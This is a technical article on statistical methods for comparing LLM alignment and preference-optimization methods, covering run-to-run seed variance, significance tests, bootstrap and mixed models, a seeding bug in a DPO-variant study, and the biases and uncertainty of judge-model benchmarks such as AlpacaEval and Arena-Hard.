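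The difference is 3.1 points. If these spreads are ordinary sample standard deviations, its standard error is 0.9 and *t* is 3.4 with three degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.04 and a 95% interval from 0.2 to 5.9 points. This is reasonable evidence that GAPO is better on this model, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. The same table shows GAPO ahead of its closest competitor by 0.8 points on a Llama model and 0.6 on a Gemma model. If the spread on those models is similar, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so variation between runs could easily produce leads this small.

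With so few runs, the Welch test relies on scores being normally distributed across runs. A permutation test avoids this assumption by shuffling the method labels among the runs. But with three runs per method, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. That minimum falls to 0.03 with four runs per method and 0.008 with five.

### Pairing runs by seed

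If both methods use the same seeds, an analyst can subtract the scores seed by seed and apply a paired *t* test to the differences. Two studies show that pairing helps in some cases but not in others. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared a new method with GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks. At 1.5 billion parameters, the gains for the three seeds were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. The paired 95% interval is 1.8 to 2.6 points, while the Welch interval, which ignores the pairing, is about 1.0 to 3.4.

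*Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports gains of 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points over DAPO, a relative of GRPO, on three training seeds. Its paired test gives p = 0.012 and an interval of 1.6 to 4.7 points. The Welch interval is narrower, at 2.4 to 3.9, because the two methods did well on different seeds and the paired test has fewer degrees of freedom.

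Two methods trained with the same seed may have little in common once their rollouts diverge. Pairing makes more sense when the runs in each pair share something substantial, such as starting from the same supervised checkpoint, with a different checkpoint for each pair. The analyst should choose between a paired and an unpaired test before seeing the scores, since picking whichever gives the narrower interval afterwards would overstate the evidence.

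### Combining runs and questions

The Welch test leaves out part of the question noise. All runs answer the same questions, so a set of questions that happens to favor method A favors it in every run and adds nothing to the spread between runs. The test therefore supports the claim that A beats B on this benchmark when training is repeated. To extend the claim to new questions of the same kind, the analyst can add the missing term:

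SE = √(s_A²/S + s_B²/S + ω²/n)

To estimate ω², the analyst averages each method's marks on each question over the runs, subtracts B's average from A's, and takes the variance of these differences across questions. This slightly overstates ω² because the averages still contain some of the remaining noise.

A two-level bootstrap does the same job by resampling. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, developed it for BERT, an older language model that they pretrained 25 times:

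1. Draw S runs of each method with replacement. If the runs are paired, draw the same seeds for both methods.
2. Draw *n* questions with replacement, and use this one set for every run.
3. Average each method's marks over the drawn runs and questions, and record the difference.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the 95% interval.

In one example, they compared two ways of reducing a model's gender bias, using 25 training runs of each and a test based on 60 occupations. Resampling both runs and occupations gave p = 0.13, while resampling only the runs gave p = 0.005 and only the occupations p = 0.053. An analyst who resampled only the runs would have reported strong evidence for a difference that may not exist.

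The bootstrap needs more runs than most alignment papers have. With three runs, one resample in nine consists of the same run three times, and the resampled averages vary too little. If training-seed variance dominates, a nominal 95% interval from three runs per method covers the true value only about 80% of the time.

A mixed model is a better choice for small numbers of runs. It is a regression that treats some of its terms as random draws from a population:

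mark = method + question + (question × method) + run + remainder

The method term is fixed, and its estimate is the difference the analyst wants. The other terms are random, and the software estimates their variances, which correspond to those in the formula for Var(A − B). A logistic version handles right-or-wrong marks. The analyst should use *t* multipliers that account for the number of runs, because even thousands of marks from six checkpoints represent only six training runs.

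### Twenty variants of DPO

Li's March 2026 study tested alignment methods with repeated training runs, about 240 in total. The runs covered eight algorithms at up to four model sizes, 20 versions of DPO with five runs each, and several side experiments. All the models came from the Qwen 2.5 family. The methods shared the same code and optimizer, and most of the training data came from the same school mathematics problems.

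The DPO experiment used GSM8K and models with 1.5 billion parameters. Li used a Welch test to compare plain DPO with each of the 19 variants. A Bonferroni correction for the 19 comparisons lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0026.

| Variant | Average | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
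| SPPO | 52.60 | 1.45 | +2.84 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| Plain DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | < 0.0001 |

The variants not listed fell between IPO and AlphaPO. Only SimPO differed significantly from plain DPO, and it was 11.5 points worse. Li concludes that changes to the loss function (the formula that training minimizes) are worth about 1 point, and advises developers to use plain DPO.

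The experiment had too few runs to reliably detect most real improvements. Li states that five runs per variant give 80% power to detect a difference of 1 point, or 0.8 standard deviations. But a *t* test with five runs per method has about 20% power at that effect size. Reaching 80% power takes a difference of about 2.0 standard deviations, or roughly 4.5 points given plain DPO's standard deviation of 2.27 points. At the corrected threshold, the difference must be about 3.4 standard deviations, or nearly 8 points. Detecting 0.8 standard deviations with 80% power would require 26 runs per method, even without a correction.

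ORPO's lead of 4.1 points is therefore unresolved, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 6.9 points before the correction and roughly −2 to +10 after it. For most other variants, the uncorrected interval extends about three points or more to either side, so a real gain of 2 points would easily fit within it. Li also used each variant's published default settings, which is common practice but could miss gains from tuning.

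### When the seed does not reach the data

After training many of the models, Li found a more basic problem. Runs with nominally different seeds had produced identical models. For example, DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored exactly 51.18% under three seeds. DistributedSampler, the component of the training library PyTorch that shuffles the examples and divides them among processors, takes its own seed, which defaults to zero. Li's code never passed the run's seed to it, so every run saw the examples in the same order. The runs had no other source of randomness because they started from pretrained weights and used no rollouts.

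Li corrected the code and retrained five methods at this size with three seeds each:

| Method | Before the fix | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90 | 55.19 | 53.98 | 54.36 | 0.72 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54 | 52.16 | 52.01 | 52.24 | 0.27 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33 | 53.22 | 48.90 | 51.15 | 2.17 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58 | 49.43 | 48.22 | 49.08 | 0.75 |
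| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85 | 38.06 | 41.09 | 38.67 | 2.18 |

The standard deviations here use S − 1 as the divisor, whereas Li's own figures for these runs use S and are therefore 18% smaller. The order of the methods stayed the same, but DPO and SimPO each had an old score higher than all three of their new ones, apparently because the single data order had suited both.

The defect also affects the comparison of DPO variants. In 12 of the 20 variants, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss, which suggests that they were five copies of one run. Yet every variant's scores differ between runs, and the evaluation used temperature zero. Li doesn't name the 12 variants or explain why the scores differ. If the differences came from rounding during evaluation, the Welch test treated evaluation noise as training-seed variance, and each of those variants effectively has only one run.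 The p-values for these variants aren't reliable evidence for or against a difference.

The 15 corrected runs are better evidence, and they partly contradict the summary. All three IPO runs beat all three DPO runs, by an average of 3.2 points (p about 0.01, 95% interval 1.5 to 4.8). Wang's rule gives a question noise of 1.4 points for two single checkpoints on GSM8K, and even if we add all of it, the lead is still about two standard errors. SimPO trails DPO by 10.4 points in these runs, again with p of about 0.01. The runs therefore support the poor result for SimPO at this size, but the claim that the loss function changes the score by only about 1 point seems too strong.

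A spread of exactly zero is a clear warning, but a nonzero spread does not prove that the seed works. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images, used a seed that set the initial values of the added weights but did not control the data shuffle. Scores still varied by up to about a point, which the paper describes as a lower bound on the spread. Hardware can also make runs differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives code that seeds Python, NumPy and PyTorch together, but warns that GPU runs may still not be identical.

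A few short training runs are enough for a check:

1. Save the identifiers of the first few hundred training examples under two seeds. Their order should differ.
2. If the method adds weights, compare them before the first training step. They should differ as well.
3. In reinforcement learning, compare the first answers sampled for one prompt.
4. Train twice with the same seed and once with another. The first two runs show how much variation comes from the hardware, and the third should differ from them by more.
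5. After full training, compare the final losses and the files of weights. Exact matches mean that the runs are copies.

### Rankings at different model sizes

Li's other main finding is that the best method depends on model size. The table gives GSM8K scores under the strict grading rule, which requires the expected answer format. SGRPO is a version of GRPO.

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
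|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | | |

SimPO is the worst of these methods at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7 billion parameters. SFT drops from the best offline method at 1.5 billion to the worst at 7 billion.

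In the 7-billion column, the spread is either zero or missing, so the column amounts to one run per method. For a rough check, we can use the spread from the corrected runs at 1.5 billion, where the five methods together give a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of 2.1 points. SimPO's 9.4-point lead over SFT is far outside that range, but its 2.0-point lead over DPO is within it. At 3 billion parameters, DPO scored 16.5 with one seed and 12.4 with another, so the seed determines whether it beats KTO's single run.

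The grading rule matters even more. When Li's program searched the 7-billion-parameter models' answers more flexibly, DPO came first with 85.0% and SimPO fell to fourth of five with 81.0%. SFT was last under both rules, so its decline is more robust than SimPO's rise, which Li attributes partly to better formatting.

The 7-billion-parameter models also used LoRA, while the smaller ones in the table used full fine-tuning. Li tested both methods at 3 billion parameters and found little difference, but did not run full fine-tuning at 7 billion.

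On other benchmarks the methods hardly differed. Five of them scored between 26.5% and 27.0% on the 5,000 problems of MATH, where the standard error of a single score is about 0.6 points. This range is too small to support any ranking, including Li's report that SimPO rose from last to second. On three tests of general reasoning, the averages of six methods were within half a point of each other. These results show that training on school mathematics did little to improve performance on other tasks, but they don't show how the methods would compare after training on broader data.

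### How much scores vary between runs

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek three times with the same recipe, and the runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect the paper had measured from changing the data or recipe, so it withdrew five conclusions. One effect held up because it was based on 15 separately trained models rather than a single pair.

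The low run also failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. This looks more like an occasional training failure than ordinary variation between seeds. A *t* test handles such data badly because the average of two good runs and one failed run doesn't describe either kind of run.

Most other studies with repeated runs report smaller spreads. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), for example, used reinforcement learning to train models of two sizes to write code. The figures below are as published, except for Li's row, which covers the corrected runs. Nearly every figure is based on three runs.

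| Study | Model size and training | Score | Standard deviation between runs, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | 35 billion, SFT | Greek reasoning | 4.4 |
| Li | 1.5 billion, five methods | GSM8K | 0.3 to 2.2 |
| Cho and colleagues | 7 billion, GAPO and SimPO | AlpacaEval 2 | 0.7 and 1.4 |
| *MLToolBench* | 35 billion, reinforcement learning | Machine learning tasks | 1.0 |
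| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7 billion, reinforcement learning | LiveCodeBench | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32 billion, reinforcement learning | LiveCodeBench | up to 0.5 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 1.5 and 7 billion, reinforcement learning | Six mathematics benchmarks, 32 answers per question | 0.4 to 0.6 |

The smallest spreads come partly from averaging over several benchmarks and many answers. Model size does not reliably predict the spread, since the largest spread in the table and one of the moderate ones both come from 35-billion-parameter models.

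The advantage of one method over another can also depend on the seed. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports its method's gain over GRPO for each seed. On the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, the gain for a 4-billion-parameter model was 1.2 points with seed 42 and 7.9 with seed 43. For a 2-billion-parameter model, it ranged from 8.9 to 17.4 points over five seeds. The method beat GRPO with every seed, so the claim that it is better is well supported, but a single run would have given a poor estimate of the gain.

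*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared GRPO with a variant of it on three training seeds, and which method did better on single attempts depended on the seed. The variant won by 1.0 point with the seed used in the main experiment but lost by 0.1 and 0.5 points with the other two. With all three seeds, the variant solved more problems at least once in 256 attempts, leading by 2.3 to 4.4 points.

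### Seeds in safety training

Safety scores also vary between runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless instruction data, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and measured how many of 440 unsafe requests the models fulfilled. Fine-tuning made the models less safe in every case. But after four passes through one dataset, models from the same training setup fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Randomness in sampling the answers may account for part of that gap.

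Refusals of harmless requests may be even less stable. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained models with three recipes, using two seeds for each. The rate of these refusals on one test differed by up to 8.0 points between seeds, while the rate of unsafe answers differed by at most 2.3.

Some safety effects are large enough for a few runs to establish. In *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a measure of how strongly a model's behavior depends on the prompt template fell from 23.8 to 11.9, with standard deviations of 2.4 and 1.0 over three seeds. *SafeEvo* (2026) used four seeds per condition and separately resampled its 159 harmful prompts, with intervals that excluded zero. A two-level bootstrap could have combined the two checks into one interval.

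Occasional collapse is a particular danger when a model trains against an automatic judge of harmlessness. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, one setup lowered a 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 over three seeds. *Random Is Hard to Beat* attributes this spread to single runs that collapsed. Another way of selecting training data changed accuracy by +0.1 ± 0.4 points. It may well prevent collapses, but a Welch test on these figures gives a *t* of only about 1. By the Wilson interval, three runs without a collapse are also compatible with a collapse rate of up to 56%. Showing that a method is more stable requires comparing how often runs collapse, which takes many more than three runs.

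### How many runs to budget

The number of runs needed depends on the spread between them and on the smallest difference that matters. The table gives the true difference, in points, that a two-sided *t* test detects with 80% power at the 0.05 level. The table leaves out noise from the choice of questions.

| Standard deviation between runs | 3 runs per method | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
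| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 12.3 | 8.1 | 5.3 | 3.6 |

For larger numbers of runs, the usual approximation for the number needed per method is S ≈ 2 × 7.85 × s²/δ², where *s* is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference to detect. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, Verma (2026) applies it to a standard deviation of 5 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points then takes 16 runs per method, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 99. Verma stresses that *s* must come from separate training runs. The variation between checkpoints saved during one run, or between samples of questions, is a different quantity.

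Five runs per method seem a sensible default when training is cheap. They can detect a 2-point improvement if the standard deviation is about 1 point. Three runs can detect only differences of about three standard deviations or more. The cost is often modest for small models. Li's 100 runs with DPO variants took about 30 GPU-hours. Ten runs at 7 billion parameters took 58 GPU-hours, which cost roughly $175 at the price Li assumes.

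A pilot with three runs estimates *s* only roughly. For the Greek model, the estimate is 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 27.7. In two cases in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of simulated control tasks, three runs happened to agree closely, but 17 more runs revealed a wider spread. If several methods have similar spreads, pooling their variances gives a more stable estimate.

The team should fix the number of runs in advance and report every score, including those of failed runs. Choosing a supposedly good seed is no substitute for multiple runs. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compared five seeds across a range of language tasks and found that none, including the popular 42, was consistently best.

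Sometimes a team can afford only one run per method. *SHARD* (2026), a paper on safety training, could not retrain all its models, so it sampled new answers from the existing ones five times and stated that this does not replace retraining. With one run per method, a paper can still compare the skill of its checkpoints, for example: "Our checkpoint trained with method A scored 3.0 points higher than our checkpoint trained with method B (95% interval −0.4 to 6.4). We ran each method once, so the interval does not include variation between training runs."

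Repeating only the baseline, or both methods on a smaller model, gives a rough estimate of *s*, the standard deviation across training seeds. The lead between two single runs should exceed about 2.8 × *s* before anyone attributes it to the method. If *s* is 1.5 points, the threshold is 4.2 points. This threshold accounts only for variation across training seeds and assumes that the estimate of *s* applies to both methods at full size, so a lead that barely exceeds it is still weak evidence.

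## Scores given by a judge model

No program can check whether one travel plan or cover letter is better than another, so researchers often have a judge model compare each answer to such open-ended requests with a fixed baseline model's answer. They report the share of comparisons won, called the win rate. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO and related methods this way on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. It gives a standard deviation for each AlpacaEval win rate and a confidence interval for each Arena-Hard score. The benchmarks' error estimates cover the kinds of noise that also affect a mathematics test, but not the possibility that the judge favours one model for reasons people don't share.

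### AlpacaEval 2

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. The tested model and the baseline, an early GPT-4 Turbo, each answer all of them. The judge, also a GPT-4 Turbo model, compares the two answers to each instruction and picks one. The score for that instruction is the probability the judge gave to the tested model's answer, and the raw win rate is the average of the 805 scores. Judges tend to favour one position, so the software shuffles the two answers. The order depends only on the instruction, so it is the same for every tested model.

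Judges also favour long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked the baseline model for as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%. Their remedy is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

P(judge prefers the tested model) = logistic(model + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction)

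The model term represents the tested model's overall quality relative to the baseline. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The tanh function flattens out, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from further length. To get the length-controlled win rate, the software sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all instructions. The result estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

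Correcting for response length can nearly eliminate a large gap between two models. A Mistral model trained with KTO had a raw win rate of 33.2%, against 15.8% for a version of GPT-4 that wrote less than half as much. After the correction, the rates were 29.7% and 30.2%.

Some sensitivity to length remains after the correction. Claude 2.1's corrected rate ranged from 18.2% to 30.3% under the same requests for detail or brevity. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one DPO-trained model scored from 23% to 29%, depending on the length it was told to write.

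AlpacaEval's documentation gives the ordinary standard error for the raw win rate, which is the standard deviation of the marks divided by √805. For a win rate near 50%, this is at most 1.8 percentage points, and usually less because the marks are fractional. To compare two alignment methods, an evaluator should subtract one method's marks from the other's on each instruction and use the paired formula.

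The length-controlled rate needs a different calculation because it comes from a fitted regression. The evaluator can resample the instructions, refit the regression for both models, and record the difference between their rates each time.

### Arena-Hard

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard from 200,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. They kept 500 difficult prompts, two from each of 250 topics. For each prompt, a judge model writes its own answer before comparing two models' answers on a five-step scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. It judges each pair twice, once in each order, which gives 1,000 judgments per model.

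A Bradley-Terry model converts the judgments into scores. It assigns each model a strength θ and assumes that

P(model beats baseline) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_baseline − θ_model))

The software finds the model strengths that make the observed judgments most probable, and a model's score is the resulting probability that it beats the baseline. Because each model is compared only with the baseline, this score is equivalent to a win rate in which decisive verdicts count more.

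The Bradley-Terry model is more useful when it accounts for style. Li and colleagues add terms for length, headings, bold type and lists, much as Dubois and colleagues do for length alone. Telling a Llama model to answer in more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5 without these terms, but lowered it from 41.7 to 39.8 with them. Asking for markdown formatting lowered the model's score by 7 points when the terms were included, so the correction may be too strong.

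The published 95% intervals come from 100 bootstrap rounds, according to LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the blog post that introduced the benchmark. Most extend about two points either way. With only 100 rounds, each end of an interval depends on the two or three most extreme results on that side, and a second set of 100 rounds would typically move each end by a few tenths of a point.

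The choice of what to resample in each bootstrap round is a larger concern. The two judgments of each pair of answers form a cluster, so the bootstrap should draw whole prompts, or whole topics if those count as clusters too. Claude 3 Haiku scored 41.5, with a published interval of −2.8 to +2.5 points. At that score, the interval would be ±4.3 points with 500 plain win-or-lose verdicts and ±3.1 points with 1,000 independent ones. Ties legitimately reduce the variance, but treating the two judgments of a pair as independent would make the interval too narrow.

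SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena* describes a newer version with 500 new difficult prompts, 250 creative writing prompts, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges.

### What the published errors leave out

Scores vary with the choice of prompts and with randomness in the tested model's answers and the judge's verdicts. The variation from the judge is small. When LMSYS had GPT-4 Turbo judge the same model three times, the scores were 23.05, 22.93 and 22.75.

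Replacing the judge has a much larger effect. LMSYS scored the same models with GPT-4 Turbo and with Claude 3 Opus:

| Tested model | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Claude 3 Opus as judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 60.4 | 71.8 | +11.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46.8 | 63.6 | +16.8 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 37.9 | 30.6 | −7.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 24.8 | 34.7 | +9.9 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 23.1 | 46.6 | +23.5 |

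GPT-4 leads Yi by 14.8 points with one judge but trails it by 16.0 when Claude 3 Opus is the judge, although the published confidence intervals are only about two points either way. Claude 3 Opus gave higher scores than the first judge to models from its own developer, but Yi's score rose even more, so favouritism can't be the whole explanation. LMSYS found that Claude 3 Opus was also less likely to rate an answer as much worse, and that its ranking agreed less well with human votes.

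Dubois and colleagues ran a similar check on AlpacaEval with three judges. All three ranked the five tested models in the same order, but the gaps between models varied by judge. Mistral Large led GPT-4 by 2.5 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, by 7.7 with Claude 3 Opus, and by 11.2 when Mistral Large judged its own answers. A stable ranking across judges is therefore not enough to support a claim about the size of an improvement.

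The published error estimates also exclude variation due to the wording of the judge's prompt and the training seed. Because they exclude variation between training seeds, they would support only a claim about the two checkpoints compared, not about the alignment methods in general, even if the judge were perfect.

### Why more prompts do not reduce judge error

A judge's bias, like an unlucky training seed, affects the scores on every prompt, so adding prompts does not average it out. The standard error keeps shrinking, and the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value.

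Suppose an evaluator picks one judge from many, the judges' biases have a standard deviation of 2 points, and single marks have a standard deviation of 0.45. With 805 prompts, the usual 95% interval has a 78% chance of containing the score an average judge would give. With 8,050 prompts, the chance falls to 37%.

Messing builds this into a variance model. For N items (here, answers to be judged), V wordings of the judge's prompt and M judges, and without the terms for temperature and repeated calls, the variance of the average score is

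Var(score) = item/N + wording/V + judge/M + (item × wording)/(N × V) + (item × judge)/(N × M) + (wording × judge)/(V × M) + remainder/(N × V × M)

Each name stands for a variance. The judge term measures how much judges differ in overall strictness, and the item × judge term measures how much they disagree about particular answers after accounting for that difference. Adding items reduces every term with N in its denominator, but not wording/V, judge/M or (wording × judge)/(V × M).

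Messing tested this on 4,676 Chatbot Arena comparisons, each scored by three judges with five prompt wordings. The target was the average over all 15 combinations of judge and wording. Intervals based on a single combination covered this average reasonably often with 100 comparisons per sample, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. Coverage stayed at or above 95% for intervals that included the other terms.

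His safety data come from AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models give hazardous answers. In the latest version of the paper, which first appeared in April 2026, the variance of the average safety score divides as follows:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Judge panel (overall strictness) | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item × judge | 16.7% |
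| Wording × judge | 12.4% |
| Wording alone | under 0.5% |

These figures replace the split given earlier, which attributed 44% to disagreement about particular responses. In the safety data and in a second application, rating political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so an accurate interval would be roughly two to three times as wide.

Messing projects that using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Also using five wordings and eight repeats would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. With the original budget, using fewer items and more judges would reduce it by 9%.

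The safety demonstration is small, with 36 prompts and four models giving 141 items after three exclusions. Judges rated 94% of the answers safe, so much of the disagreement comes from perhaps eight or nine borderline cases. Three judges also give only a rough idea of how much judges in general differ. It is somewhat reassuring that the judge-related share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing dropped any one judge. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid his salary for this work.

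The 43.8% doesn't apply directly to a comparison of alignment methods, because a judge's overall strictness cancels out in the difference between two models' scores. The judge's tendency to favour a particular model doesn't cancel out, and Messing notes that his decomposition doesn't yet include this interaction. The Arena-Hard table suggests that this tendency can be very large.

Averaging the scores of several judges reduces this bias where it differs between them. When Li and colleagues combined GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the correlation with the human ranking was 96.5%, compared with 93.2% and 95.2% for the single judges. A bias that all the judges share, such as a tendency to favour long answers, remains in the average. Better judges also help. Arena, which collects the human votes, reports that a scoring model trained on them predicts people's preferences 8–10% more accurately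 than judges such as GPT-5. The scoring model's remaining errors could still favour one method over another.

### False positives from raw judge scores

Let b_A be the average amount by which the judge's marks for model A exceed the marks people would give, and b_B the same for model B. The difference in judge scores then estimates

true difference + (b_A − b_B)

When a judge model's bias affects two methods' scores equally, it cancels out of the comparison. Unequal bias looks the same as a difference in quality, and alignment methods can easily produce it because they change the length, tone and formatting of answers.

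Suppose people like A's and B's answers equally, but the judge prefers A's in 54% of direct comparisons because they are longer. A test will find a significant difference 62% of the time with 805 comparisons and 99% of the time with 3,000, instead of 5%.

Arawjo simulated judges with various biases and found that good agreement with human raters on a sample, which researchers often cite to defend judge scores, protects poorly against false positives. Agreement was measured by kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for full agreement. For ratings from 1 to 5, the false positive rate was highest when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range conventionally called "almost perfect". The rate returned to 5% only when kappa was above 0.99. For right-or-wrong marks, higher agreement lowered the risk, but a strongly biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced about 37% false positives.

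The likely reason is that agreement with people depends mostly on a judge's random errors, while false positives depend on its systematic ones. Of two judges with the same small bias, the more consistent one agrees better with people, but the test also detects its bias more easily because less random error hides it.

Arawjo also found the problem in a real dataset of 860 essays by English learners on four topics. Trained raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). A panel of six judge models from six developers agreed with the raters reasonably well, with a kappa of 0.66 on a labelled sample. But the panel overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06, and the same test on its scores gave p = 0.0002. Correcting for judge bias raised p to 0.31.

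Unequal bias can also hide a real improvement. In Arawjo's simulated example, a new system prompt made answers both better and shorter, but the judge gave longer answers higher scores. The true gain was 1.5 points on a 25-point scale, but the judge's scores showed a difference of −0.08.

### Prediction-powered inference

The correction Arawjo used is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It measures the judge's bias on a small sample with human labels, subtracts it, and includes the uncertainty of that measurement in the interval. For a direct comparison of A and B, it works like this:

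1. Have the judge decide all N comparisons. Its mark is 1 if it prefers A and 0 if it prefers B.
2. Draw *n* of the comparisons at random. Have people decide these too, without telling them which model wrote which answer.
3. On each of the *n*, subtract the judge's mark from the human mark. Call the average of these differences d̄ and their standard deviation s_d.
4. Add d̄ to the judge's average over all N comparisons. This is the corrected estimate.
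5. With s_J for the standard deviation of the judge's marks, compute

SE = √(s_J²/N + s_d²/n)

Suppose the judge prefers A in 55% of 805 comparisons. The ordinary 95% interval runs from 51.6% to 58.4%, so A appears to be significantly better. People then label 100 comparisons and disagree with the judge on 20. In 12 of these only the judge prefers A, and in 8 only the people do. The human score is therefore 4 points lower on average, and s_d is 0.45. The corrected estimate is 55 − 4 = 51%, with

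SE = √(0.4975²/805 + 0.45²/100) = √(0.00031 + 0.00203) = 0.048

The estimate is 51%, with a 95% interval of 41.5% to 60.5%. The interval includes 50%, so we can't conclude that A is better, although it may be. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 100 labels, so having the judge decide another 10,000 comparisons would hardly narrow the interval.

If A and B have each been compared with a baseline instead, the evaluator can use the difference between their marks on each prompt. People then have to label both models' comparisons on the same prompts. Arawjo's software doesn't yet cover win rates, but the formula applies to a raw win rate because it is an ordinary average. It doesn't apply to a length-controlled win rate or a style-controlled Arena-Hard score.

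### When the correction is worth its cost

The 100 human labels alone would give a margin of about 9.8 points either way, so the judge's 805 verdicts barely narrow the interval. This is partly because the formula treats the labelled comparisons as separate from the 805. If they are among the 805, as in step 2, the exact margin is 8.9 points.

A refinement called power tuning gives the judge a weight λ between 0 and 1:

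estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on all N − judge's average on the *n* labelled)

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain correction, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's scores. The software estimates the best value of λ from the data, here about 0.6, which reduces the margin to 8.1 points.

How much a judge can help depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its marks and the human marks. With power tuning, *n* labels are worth about as much as

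n_effective = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

labels without a judge. For 100 labels, 805 comparisons and a win rate near 50%, this gives:

| ρ² | Equivalent number of human labels | Margin either way, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9.8 |
| 0.2 | 121 | 8.9 |
| 0.4 | 154 | 7.9 |
| 0.6 | 211 | 6.7 |
| 0.8 | 334 | 5.4 |

Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. The judge in the example has a ρ² of about 0.35. To distinguish a true win rate of 55% from 50%, the margin of error must be at most 5 points, assuming the estimate is exactly 55%. That takes about 384 human labels without a judge, 300 with this judge, and 215 with a judge whose ρ² is 0.6. Someone who can afford 300 labels might prefer to pay for 84 more and not use the judge.

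Many preference judges may fall below the threshold. On the first version of AlpacaEval, the recommended GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority of human annotators 69.2% of the time. If each answer wins about half the comparisons, this agreement rate corresponds to a ρ² of only about 0.15. The correction makes more sense where people agree with each other and labels are expensive, for example when experts check long answers for factual errors.

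It also requires the labelled comparisons to be a random sample, not just the ones that were easy to label. They must not be used to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge would then look less biased on them than on the rest. Arawjo advises at least 30 labels for each model, and his software prints no corrected statistics with fewer than 15.

A team without human labels can still run several judges from different developers and report each result separately. A method's lead is weak evidence for the method if it disappears with one reasonable judge, and stronger evidence if it holds with all of them. Even then, agreement among judges does not replace human labels, as shown by the six-judge panel that misjudged the essays.

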